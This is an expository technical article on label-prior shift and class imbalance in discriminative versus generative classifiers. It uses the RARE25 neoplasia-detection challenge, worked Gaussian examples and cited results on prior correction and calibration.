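# Label-prior shift and class imbalance in discriminative and generative classifiers

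## Two kinds of classifier and two kinds of imbalance

A classifier is a program that takes an input x, such as an image or a sentence, and assigns it a label y from a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have already labelled. These examples show what the inputs of each class look like and how often each class occurs. The class frequencies easily go out of date. A disease may appear in 10% of the images in a specialist hospital's archive but in 1% of patients at a routine clinic, and a classifier that uses the archive's frequencies at the clinic will report the disease too often. Statisticians call these frequencies the prior, written p(y), because they give the probability of each class before anyone looks at the input. Some classifiers keep the prior as a separate term, while others blend it into every output.

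*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on RARE25, a competition to detect early cancerous growth (neoplasia) in endoscopic images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that calls for regular check-ups. The public training set held 3,095 images, of which 158, or about 5%, showed neoplasia. The organisers expected routine surveillance to produce about one image with neoplasia for every hundred normal ones. They set each entry's threshold so that it detected 90% of the neoplasia, then measured the share of flagged images that actually showed it. For the best entry, this share was 32.0% on the full test set, where 12% of images showed neoplasia, and 3.5% after they resampled the test images to a ratio of one to a hundred.

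The classifier was the same in both counts. To catch 90% of the neoplasia, it had to flag roughly 27% of the normal images, which on the full test set means about 6,200 false alarms and 2,900 correct ones. If the test set had only 232 neoplasia images, there would be just as many false alarms but only about 209 correct ones. Any classifier with those error rates would show the same fall in the share of alarms that are correct. Over-reporting from outdated class frequencies is a further error, and it depends on the kind of classifier.

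### Where the prior sits

Developers train a discriminative classifier to output p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier models p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and combines it with the prior by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′), where the sum runs over all classes y′.

The term p(x|y) is the class-conditional likelihood, or how probable this input is among members of class y. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, give p(y) and p(x|y) separate parameters, so a user can change the first without changing the second. A discriminative classifier outputs the left-hand side directly, so it has no separate factor p(y) to change. Argouarc'h, Desbouvries and colleagues (2024), in *Generative vs. Discriminative Modeling Under the Lens of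 Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore call the prior explicit in the generative case and implicit in the discriminative case, where it comes from the label frequencies of the training data.

Suppose an endoscopic image is twenty times as probable under neoplasia as under normal tissue. The RARE25 training set has 158 neoplasia images and 2,937 normal ones, so Bayes' rule gives odds of 20 × 158/2,937, or a 52% probability of neoplasia. In a clinic with one neoplasia image per hundred normal ones, the odds are 20/100 and the probability is 17%. A discriminative classifier that had learned the training distribution perfectly would still output 52% in the clinic. A generative classifier would make the same mistake unless someone replaced the training frequencies in p(y) with the clinic's.

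The classifier in the example loses its calibration in the clinic. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so 52% of the images to which it gives a 52% probability of neoplasia should have it. In the clinic, only 17% of those images would. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) studied 30 medical classification tasks in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* and found that ignoring a change in disease frequency can severely affect calibration, the choice of decision threshold and estimates of performance.

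The main members of the two families differ a good deal in what they compute.

| Model | Family | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | discriminative | a weighted sum of the input's features, which an S-shaped function turns into a probability |
| Softmax network | discriminative | one score per class from a neural network; exponentiating and normalising the scores gives probabilities |
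| Naive Bayes | generative | for each class, the product of the features' separate probabilities, as if the features were independent within the class |
| Linear discriminant analysis | generative | for each class, a Gaussian (bell-shaped) density with its own mean and a covariance common to all classes |
| Normalizing flow | generative | the exact density of x, through an invertible mapping between x and simple random noise |
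| Variational autoencoder | generative | a lower bound on the log-density of x, from compressing x into a short code and reconstructing it |
| Diffusion model | generative | an approximate log-density of x, from how well the model removes noise that the user has added to x |

The last three work as classifiers when developers train either one model per class or a single model that takes the label as an extra input. They matter because older methods could not model p(x|y) well for images, which have many thousands of dimensions.

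A classifier with an explicit prior can still be wrong if its model of p(x|y) is poor. Bishop and Lasserre drew 200 training points from each of two elongated classes, labelled two points per class and fitted circular Gaussians. The purely generative fit gave a boundary at right angles to the correct one. The classes were of equal size in training, so the error came from the assumed shape. A model that uses Bayes' rule can also behave as a discriminative one. This happens when one puts Gaussian densities and a prior into the rule and then tunes all the parameters to maximise p(y|x). Bishop and Lasserre treat the result as a new model.

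### When p(x|y) stays fixed

Swapping one prior for another is correct only if nothing else has changed. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) state this condition as p(y) differing between training and test while p(x|y) stays the same. This is label-prior shift, also called label shift, prior shift, target shift or, in medicine, prevalence shift. Lipton and colleagues also require every class in the test data to occur in the training data, because reweighting can't add a class that the classifier wasn't trained on.

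Label-prior shift also changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), because the classes contribute to it in new proportions. When p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays fixed, the change is called covariate shift, and a discriminative classifier that has learned p(y|x) well needs no correction. Label frequencies can still change under covariate shift, since more inputs may come from regions where one label is likely, so new label frequencies are not enough to identify a label-prior shift. Replacing the prior to match them under covariate shift would make a correct classifier worse.

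The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the two assumptions can both hold when the input determines the label completely. Then p(y|x) is always zero or one, and multiplying by a different prior does not change it, provided no class's prior is zero. The prior matters only where classes overlap, meaning the same input is plausible under several of them.

Whether p(x|y) stays the same when p(y) changes depends largely on whether y causes x or x causes y. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. How people draw a 7 does not depend on how often they write one. Similarly, diseases cause symptoms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, by Šipka, Šulc and Matas, gives the example of plant species. A species looks the same wherever it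 grows, but how common it is varies with place and season.

The source of the label can reverse this. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, compare two labels for the same photograph of a skin lesion. A biopsy result is a proxy for the disease, which causes the lesion's appearance, so it is reasonable to assume that p(x|y) is fixed. That assumption no longer follows if the label is a dermatologist's judgement of "benign" or "suspicious", because the judgement is based on the lesion's appearance. The biopsy labels are also flawed, because doctors biopsy only lesions that already look suspicious.

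The assumption can fail with biopsy labels too. A new scanner changes every image of every class, and a disease may look different in another population. Castro and colleagues hold that nobody can correct this second kind of change without strong assumptions about its form. Coarse labels cause a subtler failure, which *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) addresses. If a disease becomes more common only among older people, the typical patient with the disease is older, so p(x|y) changes even though the disease looks the same at any given age. The weaker assumption is that p(x|y,z) stays fixed, where z is the age group.

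RARE25 combines a change in label frequencies with a change in the images. Its training images came from two Dutch centres and its validation and test images from twelve, and some training images had compression artefacts that the test images lacked. One team's results suggest that these differences affected performance. The probability that its classifier scored a neoplasia image above a normal one averaged 0.946 in cross-validation on the training data but fell to 0.771 on a separate development set. This probability depends on p(x|y) and not on p(y), so a change in label frequencies cannot explain the drop. The different images could explain it, but the cross-validation figure may also have been too optimistic because there were so few neoplasia images.

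### Wrong frequencies and scarce examples

Class imbalance means that classes have unequal numbers of training examples. The term covers two separate problems. The first is the mismatch described above between label frequencies in training and in use. The second is that a rare class may have too few examples for any model to learn what it looks like.

Either can occur without the other. A training set of three million endoscopic images, 5% of them showing neoplasia, would contain plenty of examples, but a discriminative classifier trained on it would still overestimate the probability of neoplasia in a clinic where only 1% of images show it. Argouarc'h and colleagues note that the effect of the implicit prior does not fade as the dataset grows. If a model is instead trained on twenty images of each class and used on a population where the classes are equally common, the class frequencies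 match but the model has very little to learn from. When an imbalanced training set has the same class proportions as the population the model is used on, the implicit prior is correct.

Common remedies don't separate the two kinds of imbalance. Many RARE25 teams showed their networks the neoplasia images more often than the normal ones, which changes the class frequencies the network learns but adds no new lesions to the 158. Castro and colleagues warn that rebalancing can also create a mismatch where none existed, because the network then trains on class proportions that no clinic has. Lipton and colleagues make the same point about general image recognition, where developers usually train on balanced classes but real tasks rarely have them.

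### What accuracy hides

The usual score, overall accuracy, is the share of all examples that a classifier gets right. One RARE25 team, SAINTS, reached 97.25% on the fifth of the training data that it had held back. The precision and recall that Jaspers and colleagues report for the same test fit these counts:

| | Classifier answers "neoplasia" | Classifier answers "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Neoplasia (32 images) | 21 | 11 |
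| Normal (587 images) | 6 | 581 |

The classifier missed a third of the neoplasia. A program that always answered "normal" would be 94.8% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which is the fraction of each class classified correctly, averaged over the classes, separates the two more clearly. It is 82.3% for SAINTS (the mean of 21/32 and 581/587) and 50% for the program.

If the error rates stay the same in a clinic with one neoplasia image per hundred normal ones, overall accuracy rises to 98.6% because normal images, the easier class, make up a larger share of the total. But the share of alarms that are correct falls from 78% to 39%. Balanced accuracy does not change because it ignores how common the classes are, so Jaspers and colleagues caution that it can also make a classifier look better than it is when false alarms outnumber real ones.

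Overall accuracy weights the fraction of each class classified correctly by the class's frequency in the test data, whereas balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight. With p(x|y) fixed, balanced accuracy is therefore the accuracy that the classifier would have if all classes were equally common. If the classifier was trained on classes of unequal size, reporting balanced accuracy or testing on equal numbers from each class evaluates it under a label-prior shift.

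Argouarc'h and colleagues conclude that imbalanced data harms discriminative models but not generative ones, and they attribute the difference to the prior. They may be right about the prior, but this may still leave much unexplained, because the two families also differ in the shape they assume for each class, the number of examples they need, and whether the classes share parameters. RARE25 can't be used to compare the two families, since all eleven teams entered supervised classifiers and none entered the kind of model of normal tissue that Jaspers and colleagues recommend trying.

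Prior correction can measure how much of the generative advantage comes from the prior and how much from these other differences. It multiplies a discriminative classifier's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's test prior to its training prior, then renormalises. In the example above, this turns 52% into 17%. If the prior accounted for the whole advantage, a well-calibrated discriminative classifier would then perform as well as a generative one that used the same test prior, so any remaining gap has some other cause.

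## Gaussian classes with known label frequencies

Nobody knows p(x|y) exactly for photographs or medical records, so nobody can say how well the best possible classifier would do on them. In simulated data, the inputs of each class come from a known distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the correct class probabilities for every input under any label frequencies, and we can calculate how much worse the predictions get with the wrong frequencies. Gaussian classes suit this well because a mean and a standard deviation describe each one completely.

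### What training converges to

Developers usually train a discriminative classifier by minimising cross-entropy. The loss on one training example is −log q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives to the example's actual label. The loss is zero if that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose the training data are unlimited and the classifier is flexible enough to output any probabilities at all. Among the training examples with a particular input x, a share p_train(y|x) has the label y, so their average loss is

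−Σ p_train(y|x) log q(y|x), where the sum runs over all classes y.

If there are two classes and 30% of the training examples at x belong to one of them, a classifier that gives that class probability q has an average log loss at x of −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q). The derivative is zero where 0.3/q = 0.7/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.3, so the loss is lowest when the classifier predicts the class's actual proportion in the training data at x.

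The same holds for any number of classes. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, split the average loss into two terms. One is the entropy of the true label probabilities, which measures how ambiguous the inputs are and which no classifier can reduce. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The loss is therefore smallest when q(y|x) = p_train(y|x), and by Bayes' rule

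q(y|x) = p_train(y) p(x|y) / Σ p_train(y′) p(x|y′).

The implicit prior is the factor p_train(y) in p_train(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p_train(y). Training with cross-entropy preserves this factor because it is correct for the training data. More data with the same class proportions bring the classifier closer to p_train(y|x), so they don't remove the factor. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker note in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that a classifier trained on squared error also estimates p_train(y|x), provided that training reaches the minimum.

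### Nine to one

Take a single measurement x and two classes, called left and right. The inputs of the left class have mean −1, those of the right class have mean +1, and both have standard deviation 1. The training data contain nine left examples for every right one. The ratio of the two densities, p(x|right)/p(x|left), works out at exp(2x), so the classifier that minimises cross-entropy has the log-odds

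log [q(right|x) / q(left|x)] = 2x − log 9.

This is a logistic regression with a weight of 2 and an intercept of −log 9, or −2.197. The weight comes from the distribution of the feature within each class. The intercept comes only from the class frequencies because the class means are symmetric around zero; otherwise it would also depend on the means. More training data would only make the estimate of −2.197 more precise.

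The classifier predicts "right" when the log-odds are positive, which happens when x is above 1.099. This threshold is beyond the centre of the right class, x = 1, so even an input at the centre is classified as "left", with a 45% probability of belonging to the right class. If the classes were equally common, the correct probability would be 88%.

With the training frequencies, this is still the best rule. It correctly classifies 98.2% of left inputs and 46.1% of right ones, for an overall accuracy of 93.0%. Its balanced accuracy, which is also its accuracy when the classes are equally common, is 72.1%, compared with 84.1% for a threshold at x = 0. If the frequencies are reversed, so that nine inputs in ten are from the right class, its accuracy is 0.1 × 98.2% + 0.9 × 46.1%, or 51.3%. The best rule for those frequencies has its threshold at −1.099 and reaches 93.0%, and even always predicting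 "right" would reach 90%.

The entire loss of 41.7 percentage points comes from the intercept, not from a failure in training. The data were unlimited, the model had exactly the correct form, and the right class was amply represented.

### A straight line and a curve

The figures of 98.2% and 46.1% depend on the threshold and on p(x|y), neither of which changes with the test prior. A fixed classifier's error rate is therefore a straight line when plotted against the test prior. The lowest possible error rate, which a classifier adapted to each prior would reach, is a concave curve that bends downwards towards both ends. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) describes this as a well-known result and adds that the line touches the curve at the prior for which the classifier is optimal.

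The gap between the line and the curve is the accuracy lost to the label-prior shift. Since the line is a tangent, the gap grows slowly at first, so small errors in estimating the prior reduce accuracy only slightly. If the share of right inputs rises from 10% to 20%, the classifier trained at nine to one reaches 87.8%, and the best possible accuracy is 88.8%. At 50% the gap is 12.0 points, and at 90% it is 41.7.

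Training on equal numbers from each class would put the threshold at zero. In this symmetric example, the classifier's accuracy is then 84.1% whatever the test prior. The classifier trained on unbalanced data reaches only 51.3% in the reversed case, but if the test data have nine left inputs for every right one, the balanced classifier's accuracy is 8.9 points lower. Balancing the training data replaces one implicit prior with another. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) starts from the same geometry and aims to limit the error on the worst-performing class. It uses a classical result that the best rule for the least favourable prior, where the curve peaks, also has the smallest worst-case error.

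An experiment by Saerens and colleagues shows a similar pattern in a neural network trained on limited data. They trained a small network on 500 examples of each class from Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with two Gaussian classes in twenty dimensions. They then tested it on sets of 1,000 examples in which the share of one class ranged from 10% to 90%, and repeated the experiment ten times. Without adjustment, the network's accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 90.4%. Adjusting its outputs to the true test frequencies made no difference at 50%, where the frequencies matched those of the training data, but raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% at one end of the range and from 88.5% to 92.0% at the other. The task had become easier at both ends and the unadjusted network did not benefit, so its near-constant accuracy was not a sign of robustness.

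The curve also shows why a high error on a rare class is not in itself a sign of faulty learning. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, derive formulas for the errors of the best classifier on two Gaussian classes. Without the factor that they add for the ratio of sample size to dimensions, the error on the rare class is

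Φ(−Δ/2 + log η / Δ),

where Δ is the distance between the means in standard deviations, η is the ratio of common to rare examples, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. For Δ = 2 and η = 9 this gives 53.9%, in agreement with the 46.1% recognised above. The best possible classifier misses more than half of the rare class, even when the training and test frequencies are identical.

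When class imbalance is the same in training and use, the total error of the best classifier falls as the imbalance grows. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué also claim that it rises steadily, but by their own formulas, with Δ = 2, it falls from 15.9% for equal classes to 7.0% at nine to one. The error on the rare class does rise, as they say, but that class also counts for less in the total.

### How much overlap matters

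The effect depends on how much the classes overlap. If the means are −m and +m, the log-odds are 2mx − log 9 and the threshold is at (log 9)/(2m), so the same prior moves the threshold less when the classes are further apart. Fewer inputs are also close enough to the threshold for the move to affect them. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained at a nine-to-one class ratio, with the best possible accuracy in brackets.

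| Class means | Threshold | Test data with equal classes | Test data with reversed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 2.197 | 52.1% (69.1%) | 14.0% (90.1%) |
| −1 and +1 | 1.099 | 72.1% (84.1%) | 51.3% (93.0%) |
| −2 and +2 | 0.549 | 96.1% (97.7%) | 93.3% (98.8%) |
| −3 and +3 | 0.366 | 99.8% (99.9%) | 99.6% (99.9%) |

With means at −3 and +3, the reversed frequencies raise the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points, but this makes it five times the best classifier's rate (0.38% against 0.08%). With means at −1 and +1, it is seven times as high. An experimenter who tested only on the classes at −3 and +3 would probably conclude from the small absolute difference that the training prior hardly matters. A fivefold increase in a very small error rate could be important in some uses, such as a screening programme with millions of images.

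More overlap between the classes can reduce the loss. On test data with equal class frequencies, the loss is 17.1 points with means at −0.5 and +0.5, but only 4.0 points with means at −0.1 and +0.1, because even the best classifier then reaches just 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the test frequencies are instead the reverse of those in training, the loss keeps growing with overlap, because predictions depend increasingly on the training prior. As the means converge, the classifier ends up always predicting "left" and is right 10% of the time, while always predicting "right" would give 90%.

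Khorasani and colleagues found a small effect of this kind on images. They trained a separate normalizing flow on each of three classes (cats, dogs and wild animals) in AFHQ, a set of about 15,000 photographs of animal faces. The flows supply an exact density p(x|y) for each class, so images drawn from them have known label probabilities, much as in the Gaussian example. Keeping p(x|y) fixed, they changed the class frequencies from equal to skewed, up to 70%, 20% and 10%, and compared this with adding noise to the images. At Kullback–Leibler divergences where noise made accuracy collapse, changing the class frequencies barely affected accuracy. They conclude that the type of shift matters far more than its size.

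The change in frequencies did so little because the classes barely overlap. For images drawn from these flows, the best possible classifier has an error rate of 0.23% when the classes are equally common. This is the average of the error rates for the three classes, so those rates add up to 0.69%. Even if all the errors fell on one class and every test image came from that class, this classifier's error rate could not exceed 0.69%. A change in the prior therefore could not have done much harm, whereas noise alters p(x|y) itself. The networks that Khorasani and colleagues trained on 50,000 generated images had higher error rates, from 2.0% to 3.0%, so the prior could affect their outputs somewhat more.

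The result is therefore weak evidence about harder tasks. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best possible error rate under the researchers' flows is 4.03% when the images are reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. This is also an average, and a few groups of similar classes could overlap heavily while most of the others hardly overlap. A change in the frequencies within such a group would matter much more than we would expect from the average.

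### The average prediction

Argouarc'h and colleagues approach the implicit prior through Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian uses the training data to form a probability distribution over a model's parameters θ, such as the means of the Gaussians or the weights of a regression, and averages the predictions over that distribution instead of choosing one value for θ. Argouarc'h and colleagues then average over all possible inputs to find the probability a model assigns to each label when the input is unknown.

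For a generative classifier, the average is

∫ p(y) p(x|y,θ) dx = p(y),

because any density integrates to one. This holds for every value of θ, so averaging over θ changes nothing either. The label probabilities are exactly the prior that the user chose, however badly the model has learned what the classes look like.

A discriminative classifier has no distribution over inputs, so the inputs must come from elsewhere. Using the test data gives

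∫ p(y|x,θ) p_test(x) dx,

averaged over θ. In plain words, this is the classifier's average prediction over the test inputs. No user chose it. According to Argouarc'h and colleagues, it lies between the test prior and the training prior.

In the two-Gaussian example, the class means are −1 and +1, and 90% of the training data comes from the left-hand class. The classifier gives the right-hand class an average probability of 47.0% on inputs from that class and 5.9% on inputs from the left-hand class. On data with the training frequencies, the overall average is 0.1 × 47.0% + 0.9 × 5.9% = 10%, exactly the right-hand class's training prior. With the frequencies reversed, it is 0.9 × 47.0% + 0.1 × 5.9% = 42.9%. The average rises because the test inputs have shifted to the right, but it is still less than half the right-hand class's true frequency of 90%.

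Tasche (2013), in *The Law of Total Odds*, proves the general result for two classes. His equation amounts to a weighted average:

average prediction = (1 − k) p_test(y) + k p_train(y).

The weight k is one minus the difference between the two averages above, so here it is 1 − (0.470 − 0.059) = 0.589. Tasche also shows that k is never larger than one and never smaller than the area the two densities share, which is 0.317 here. A classifier is therefore always pulled some distance towards its training prior when the classes overlap. The pull varies with the separation of the classes as follows.

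| Class means | Weight k of the training prior | Average probability of "right" when its true share is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.90 | 18.3% |
| −1 and +1 | 0.59 | 42.9% |
| −2 and +2 | 0.10 | 81.7% |
| −3 and +3 | 0.007 | 89.5% |

Tasche is concerned about people using the average prediction to estimate how common a class has become. In credit rating, for example, an analyst may average the predicted default probabilities of current borrowers to forecast the overall default rate. If the change since training is a label-prior shift, that forecast stays too close to the old rate. *Shift Happens* describes the same error for individual classes, where a classifier trained with cross-entropy often overestimates some and underestimates others on average after the class distribution changes.

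Argouarc'h and colleagues illustrate their account with three Gaussian classes in two dimensions. The classes make up 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 of the training data, and the test data have these frequencies in reverse order. The classifier is a multinomial logistic regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. As noise makes the classes overlap more, the average prediction moves away from the test frequencies and towards the training frequencies, in agreement with the table above. The average would equal the test frequencies if the classes did not overlap, since each input would then determine its label, and the training frequencies if they overlapped completely, since the inputs would then carry no information about the label.

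With three or more classes, however, the average predicted probability of a class need not lie between its training and test priors. Suppose that classes A and B have identical inputs, that class C looks entirely different, and that the training data contain equal numbers of each. In the test data, A still makes up a third, but B falls to a sixth and C rises to a half. The classifier gives A and B 50% each on every input from either class, so the average probability of A is 25%, although its frequency is one third in both datasets. The middle class in the example of Argouarc'h and colleagues also has the same frequency in both datasets, 2/6, so its average could similarly differ from 2/6.

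A weaker result holds for any number of classes if the classifier has learned p_train(y|x) exactly. The average prediction is then no further from the training prior than the test prior is, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training prior. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that passing two distributions through the same random process cannot make them easier to tell apart. Here the process takes a class, draws an input from it, and then draws a label from the classifier's probabilities for that input. This process leaves the training prior unchanged and turns the test prior into the average prediction. The pull towards the training prior therefore applies in the three-class case too, but to the class frequencies taken together, not necessarily to each one.

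### Why this is not uncertainty about parameters

Because Argouarc'h and colleagues study uncertainty, readers might naturally interpret the implicit prior as another case of epistemic uncertainty, which arises when a model is trained on too little data. The training data are then compatible with many values of θ, and these values lead to different predictions. More data narrow the range, and a Bayesian model can quantify how wide it still is.

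The implicit prior, by contrast, can be wrong for the test data even when there is no uncertainty about the parameters. In the two-Gaussian example, unlimited training data determine the weight and the intercept exactly, so every value of θ that remains plausible gives the same prediction. At x = 0, halfway between the classes, that prediction is a 10% probability of "right". If the classes are equally common in the test data, the correct probability is 50%, so the prediction is 40 percentage points too low. Developers often inspect the spread of a model's predictions to find inputs that it handles poorly, but here the spread is zero at every input and doesn't reveal the error.

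Collecting more data in the same proportions would give the user less reason to doubt the wrong prediction. With a small training set, the predictions at x = 0 might range from 5% to 20%, and a cautious user would treat them as rough. As the data grow, the range narrows toward 10%.

*Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) draws a related distinction between missing inputs and under-represented labels. If the training data lack inputs of a certain kind, such as scans of elderly patients, a fully Bayesian model mostly becomes more uncertain about them. If the training data contain too few examples of a certain label, the decision boundary is in the wrong place. The model cannot detect this second problem from the training data, because examples of every class are present and only their frequencies are those of another population.

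If a rare class also has too few examples to cover its variety, the spread of a Bayesian model's predictions can reveal that shortage, but not the effect of the class's frequency.

### How far the argument reaches

The derivation shows that an uncorrected discriminative classifier uses the training prior, but developers can correct for this without retraining. In the two-Gaussian example, adding log 9 to the intercept removes the training prior and gives the best classifier for equally frequent classes, with an accuracy of 84.1%. Adding 2 log 9 instead gives the best classifier for the reversed frequencies, with an accuracy of 93.0%. This is prior correction applied to the log-odds.

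Developers can also deal with the prior during training. Le Folgoc and colleagues use the example of 679 lung nodules, 357 of them malignant and 322 benign. A simple network that predicted malignancy from seven facts about the patient and the nodule was about 75% accurate, with similar error rates in both groups. In a screening programme where one nodule in a hundred is malignant, it would wrongly flag about a quarter of the benign ones. Their remedy changes the training objective. Where ordinary training maximises p(y|x,w) for each example, w being the network's parameters, theirs maximises

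p(y|x,w) / p(y|w).

The denominator is the average probability that the network gives to the label over the true population. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals p(x|y,w)/p(x), and p(x) does not depend on w. The network still outputs label probabilities, but it is now trained, like a generative model, to account for the inputs within each class. A prediction of "benign" adds little to the objective if the network would have predicted "benign" without seeing the nodule.

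Le Folgoc and colleagues consider it misguided to correct only the predictions when the training data are at fault, because a model trained on the wrong prevalence is likely to learn wrong associations between inputs and labels. This objection is partly valid for a model that is too simple for its data, because the number of examples in each class affects which approximation it learns. The objection does not apply to the two-Gaussian example, where the logistic regression has the right form and its weight is 2 at any class ratio. Changing the intercept after training therefore gives exactly the same classifier as training on the right frequencies.

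A generative classifier has no advantage if it keeps the training frequencies. If linear discriminant analysis takes p(y) from the nine-to-one training counts, it has the same threshold as the logistic regression, 1.099, and the same accuracy on the reversed frequencies, 51.3%. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué tested linear discriminant analysis and its quadratic variant, which gives each class its own covariance, at class ratios from 1:1 to 1:400. They report that the parametric models, which include both forms of discriminant analysis and logistic regression, deteriorated earlier than ensembles of decision trees.

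This also limits what the Bayesian comparison shows. The generative model's label probabilities equal the chosen prior, whether or not that prior is a good one. If the user leaves it at the training frequencies, the model gives the right-hand class a probability of 10% when its true share is 90%. The discriminative classifier's average prediction for that class is closer, at 42.9%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 10% is an average over inputs drawn from the generative model, and the 42.9% is an average over real test inputs. On those test inputs, the generative classifier with the old prior would also average 42.9%, because the two classifiers agree on every input.

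On these Gaussian classes, the two classifiers differ only if one has a better prior than the other. An experiment that gives the test prior only to the generative classifier therefore measures, at least in part, how much knowing that prior helps. This is relevant to the image experiments in the same paper by Argouarc'h and colleagues.

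## Logistic regression against discriminant analysis and naive Bayes

Real datasets are finite, and their classes are seldom exactly Gaussian with the same covariance, so logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis can differ in more than their priors. Statistical results on how linear classifiers behave under these conditions help separate errors caused by class frequencies from those caused by an unsuitable model or too few examples.

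### What the class frequencies change

Logistic regression treats the log-odds of two classes as a linear function of the features:

log [p(1|x) / p(0|x)] = α + βᵀx,

where α is the intercept and β contains one slope for each feature. By Bayes' rule, the left-hand side equals

log [p(x|1) / p(x|0)] + log [p(1) / p(0)].

The class frequencies appear only in the second term, which does not depend on x. So if the log-odds are linear in x under one prior, they are linear under every other prior, with the same slopes and a different intercept.

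Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies. A random sample of the population would contain very few people with a rare disease, so researchers recruit patients and healthy people separately, often in similar numbers. The class frequencies in the sample therefore differ from those in the population. Anderson showed in 1972 that researchers could still fit an ordinary logistic regression and ignore how they had collected the data, provided that the features were discrete. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, removed that restriction. Researchers can estimate the odds ratios and their large-sample variances as if they had followed a random sample of people over time. An odds ratio is e raised to the power of a slope, or the factor by which the odds of disease change when a feature increases by one unit.

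Odds ratios don't need the intercept, but probabilities do. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the correction for political scientists who study wars and coups. If positive examples make up a share s of the sample and a share τ of the population, one subtracts

ln [ (1 − τ)/τ × s/(1 − s) ]

from the fitted intercept. For a sample that is half positive, from a population that is 1% positive, this is ln 99, or 4.60. A prediction of 50% then becomes 1%, and a prediction of 90% becomes 8.3%. Developers apply the same correction to neural networks.

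King and Zeng's data have 303,814 rows, one for each pair of countries in each year, and in 1,042 of them the pair was at war. A researcher could keep all the wars and an equal number of peaceful rows, discard the other 99%, and subtract ln(302,772/1,042), or 5.67, from the fitted intercept. King and Zeng consider the loss of precision small, because the rare examples carry most of the information. They see little benefit in collecting more than about two to five common examples for each rare one, unless the common ones cost almost nothing to collect.

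The correction works only if the researcher selects examples by their label alone. King and Zeng describe a study that compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who do not have the disease. These patients had also sought care, found a specialist and had the right tests. Their features therefore differ from those of liver cancer patients in general, and p(x|y) differs between the sample and the population. The slopes will be wrong, and changing the intercept cannot correct them.

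### When the log-odds are not linear

The slopes can also depend on the class frequencies when the model has the wrong form. Suppose one class has mean 0 and variance 1, and the other has mean 2 and variance 9. The true log-odds then contain an x² term, which neither logistic regression nor linear discriminant analysis can represent. Each method fits a straight line whose slope depends on how many training examples come from each class.

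In linear discriminant analysis, this happens through the pooled variance, which is the average of the two class variances weighted by class size. With nine examples from the narrow class for every one from the wide class, the pooled variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. With equal classes it is 5. The slope is the difference between the means divided by the pooled variance, so it is 1.11 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. The table compares these slopes with numerically computed slopes for the logistic regression that minimises cross-entropy on unlimited data.

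| Share of the wide class in training | Pooled variance | Slope, discriminant analysis | Slope, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0% | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| close to 100% | 9.0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Both families are affected, but the generative one changes more between the 10% and 50% rows. A user of linear discriminant analysis can replace p(y) at any time, but the pooled variance is part of the model of p(x|y) and still depends on the training frequencies. For example, at x = 3 the true probability of the wide class is 97% when the classes are equally common. With p(y) set to 50% for each class, the model trained at nine to one gives 90% and the model trained on equal classes gives 69%. Both models place the decision boundary at x = 1, midway between the means. With several features, a change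 in the pooled covariance can also rotate the boundary.

Quadratic discriminant analysis removes this dependence because it estimates a separate covariance for each class. It must then estimate the rare class's covariance from that class's examples alone, which may be too few.

For logistic regression, the change in slope limits what prior correction can achieve. The model trained on classes at nine to one has an accuracy of 64.9% on test data with equal classes. Adding log 9 to its intercept raises this to 71.7%, while a logistic regression trained on equal classes reaches 72.8%. The correction therefore recovers 6.8 of the 7.9 percentage points. Le Folgoc and colleagues object that correcting only the predictions leaves wrong associations in place, and in this example those associations account for the remaining 1.1 points. Restricting the model to a straight line lowers accuracy more,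 by 5.6 points, since the best possible classifier would reach 78.4%.

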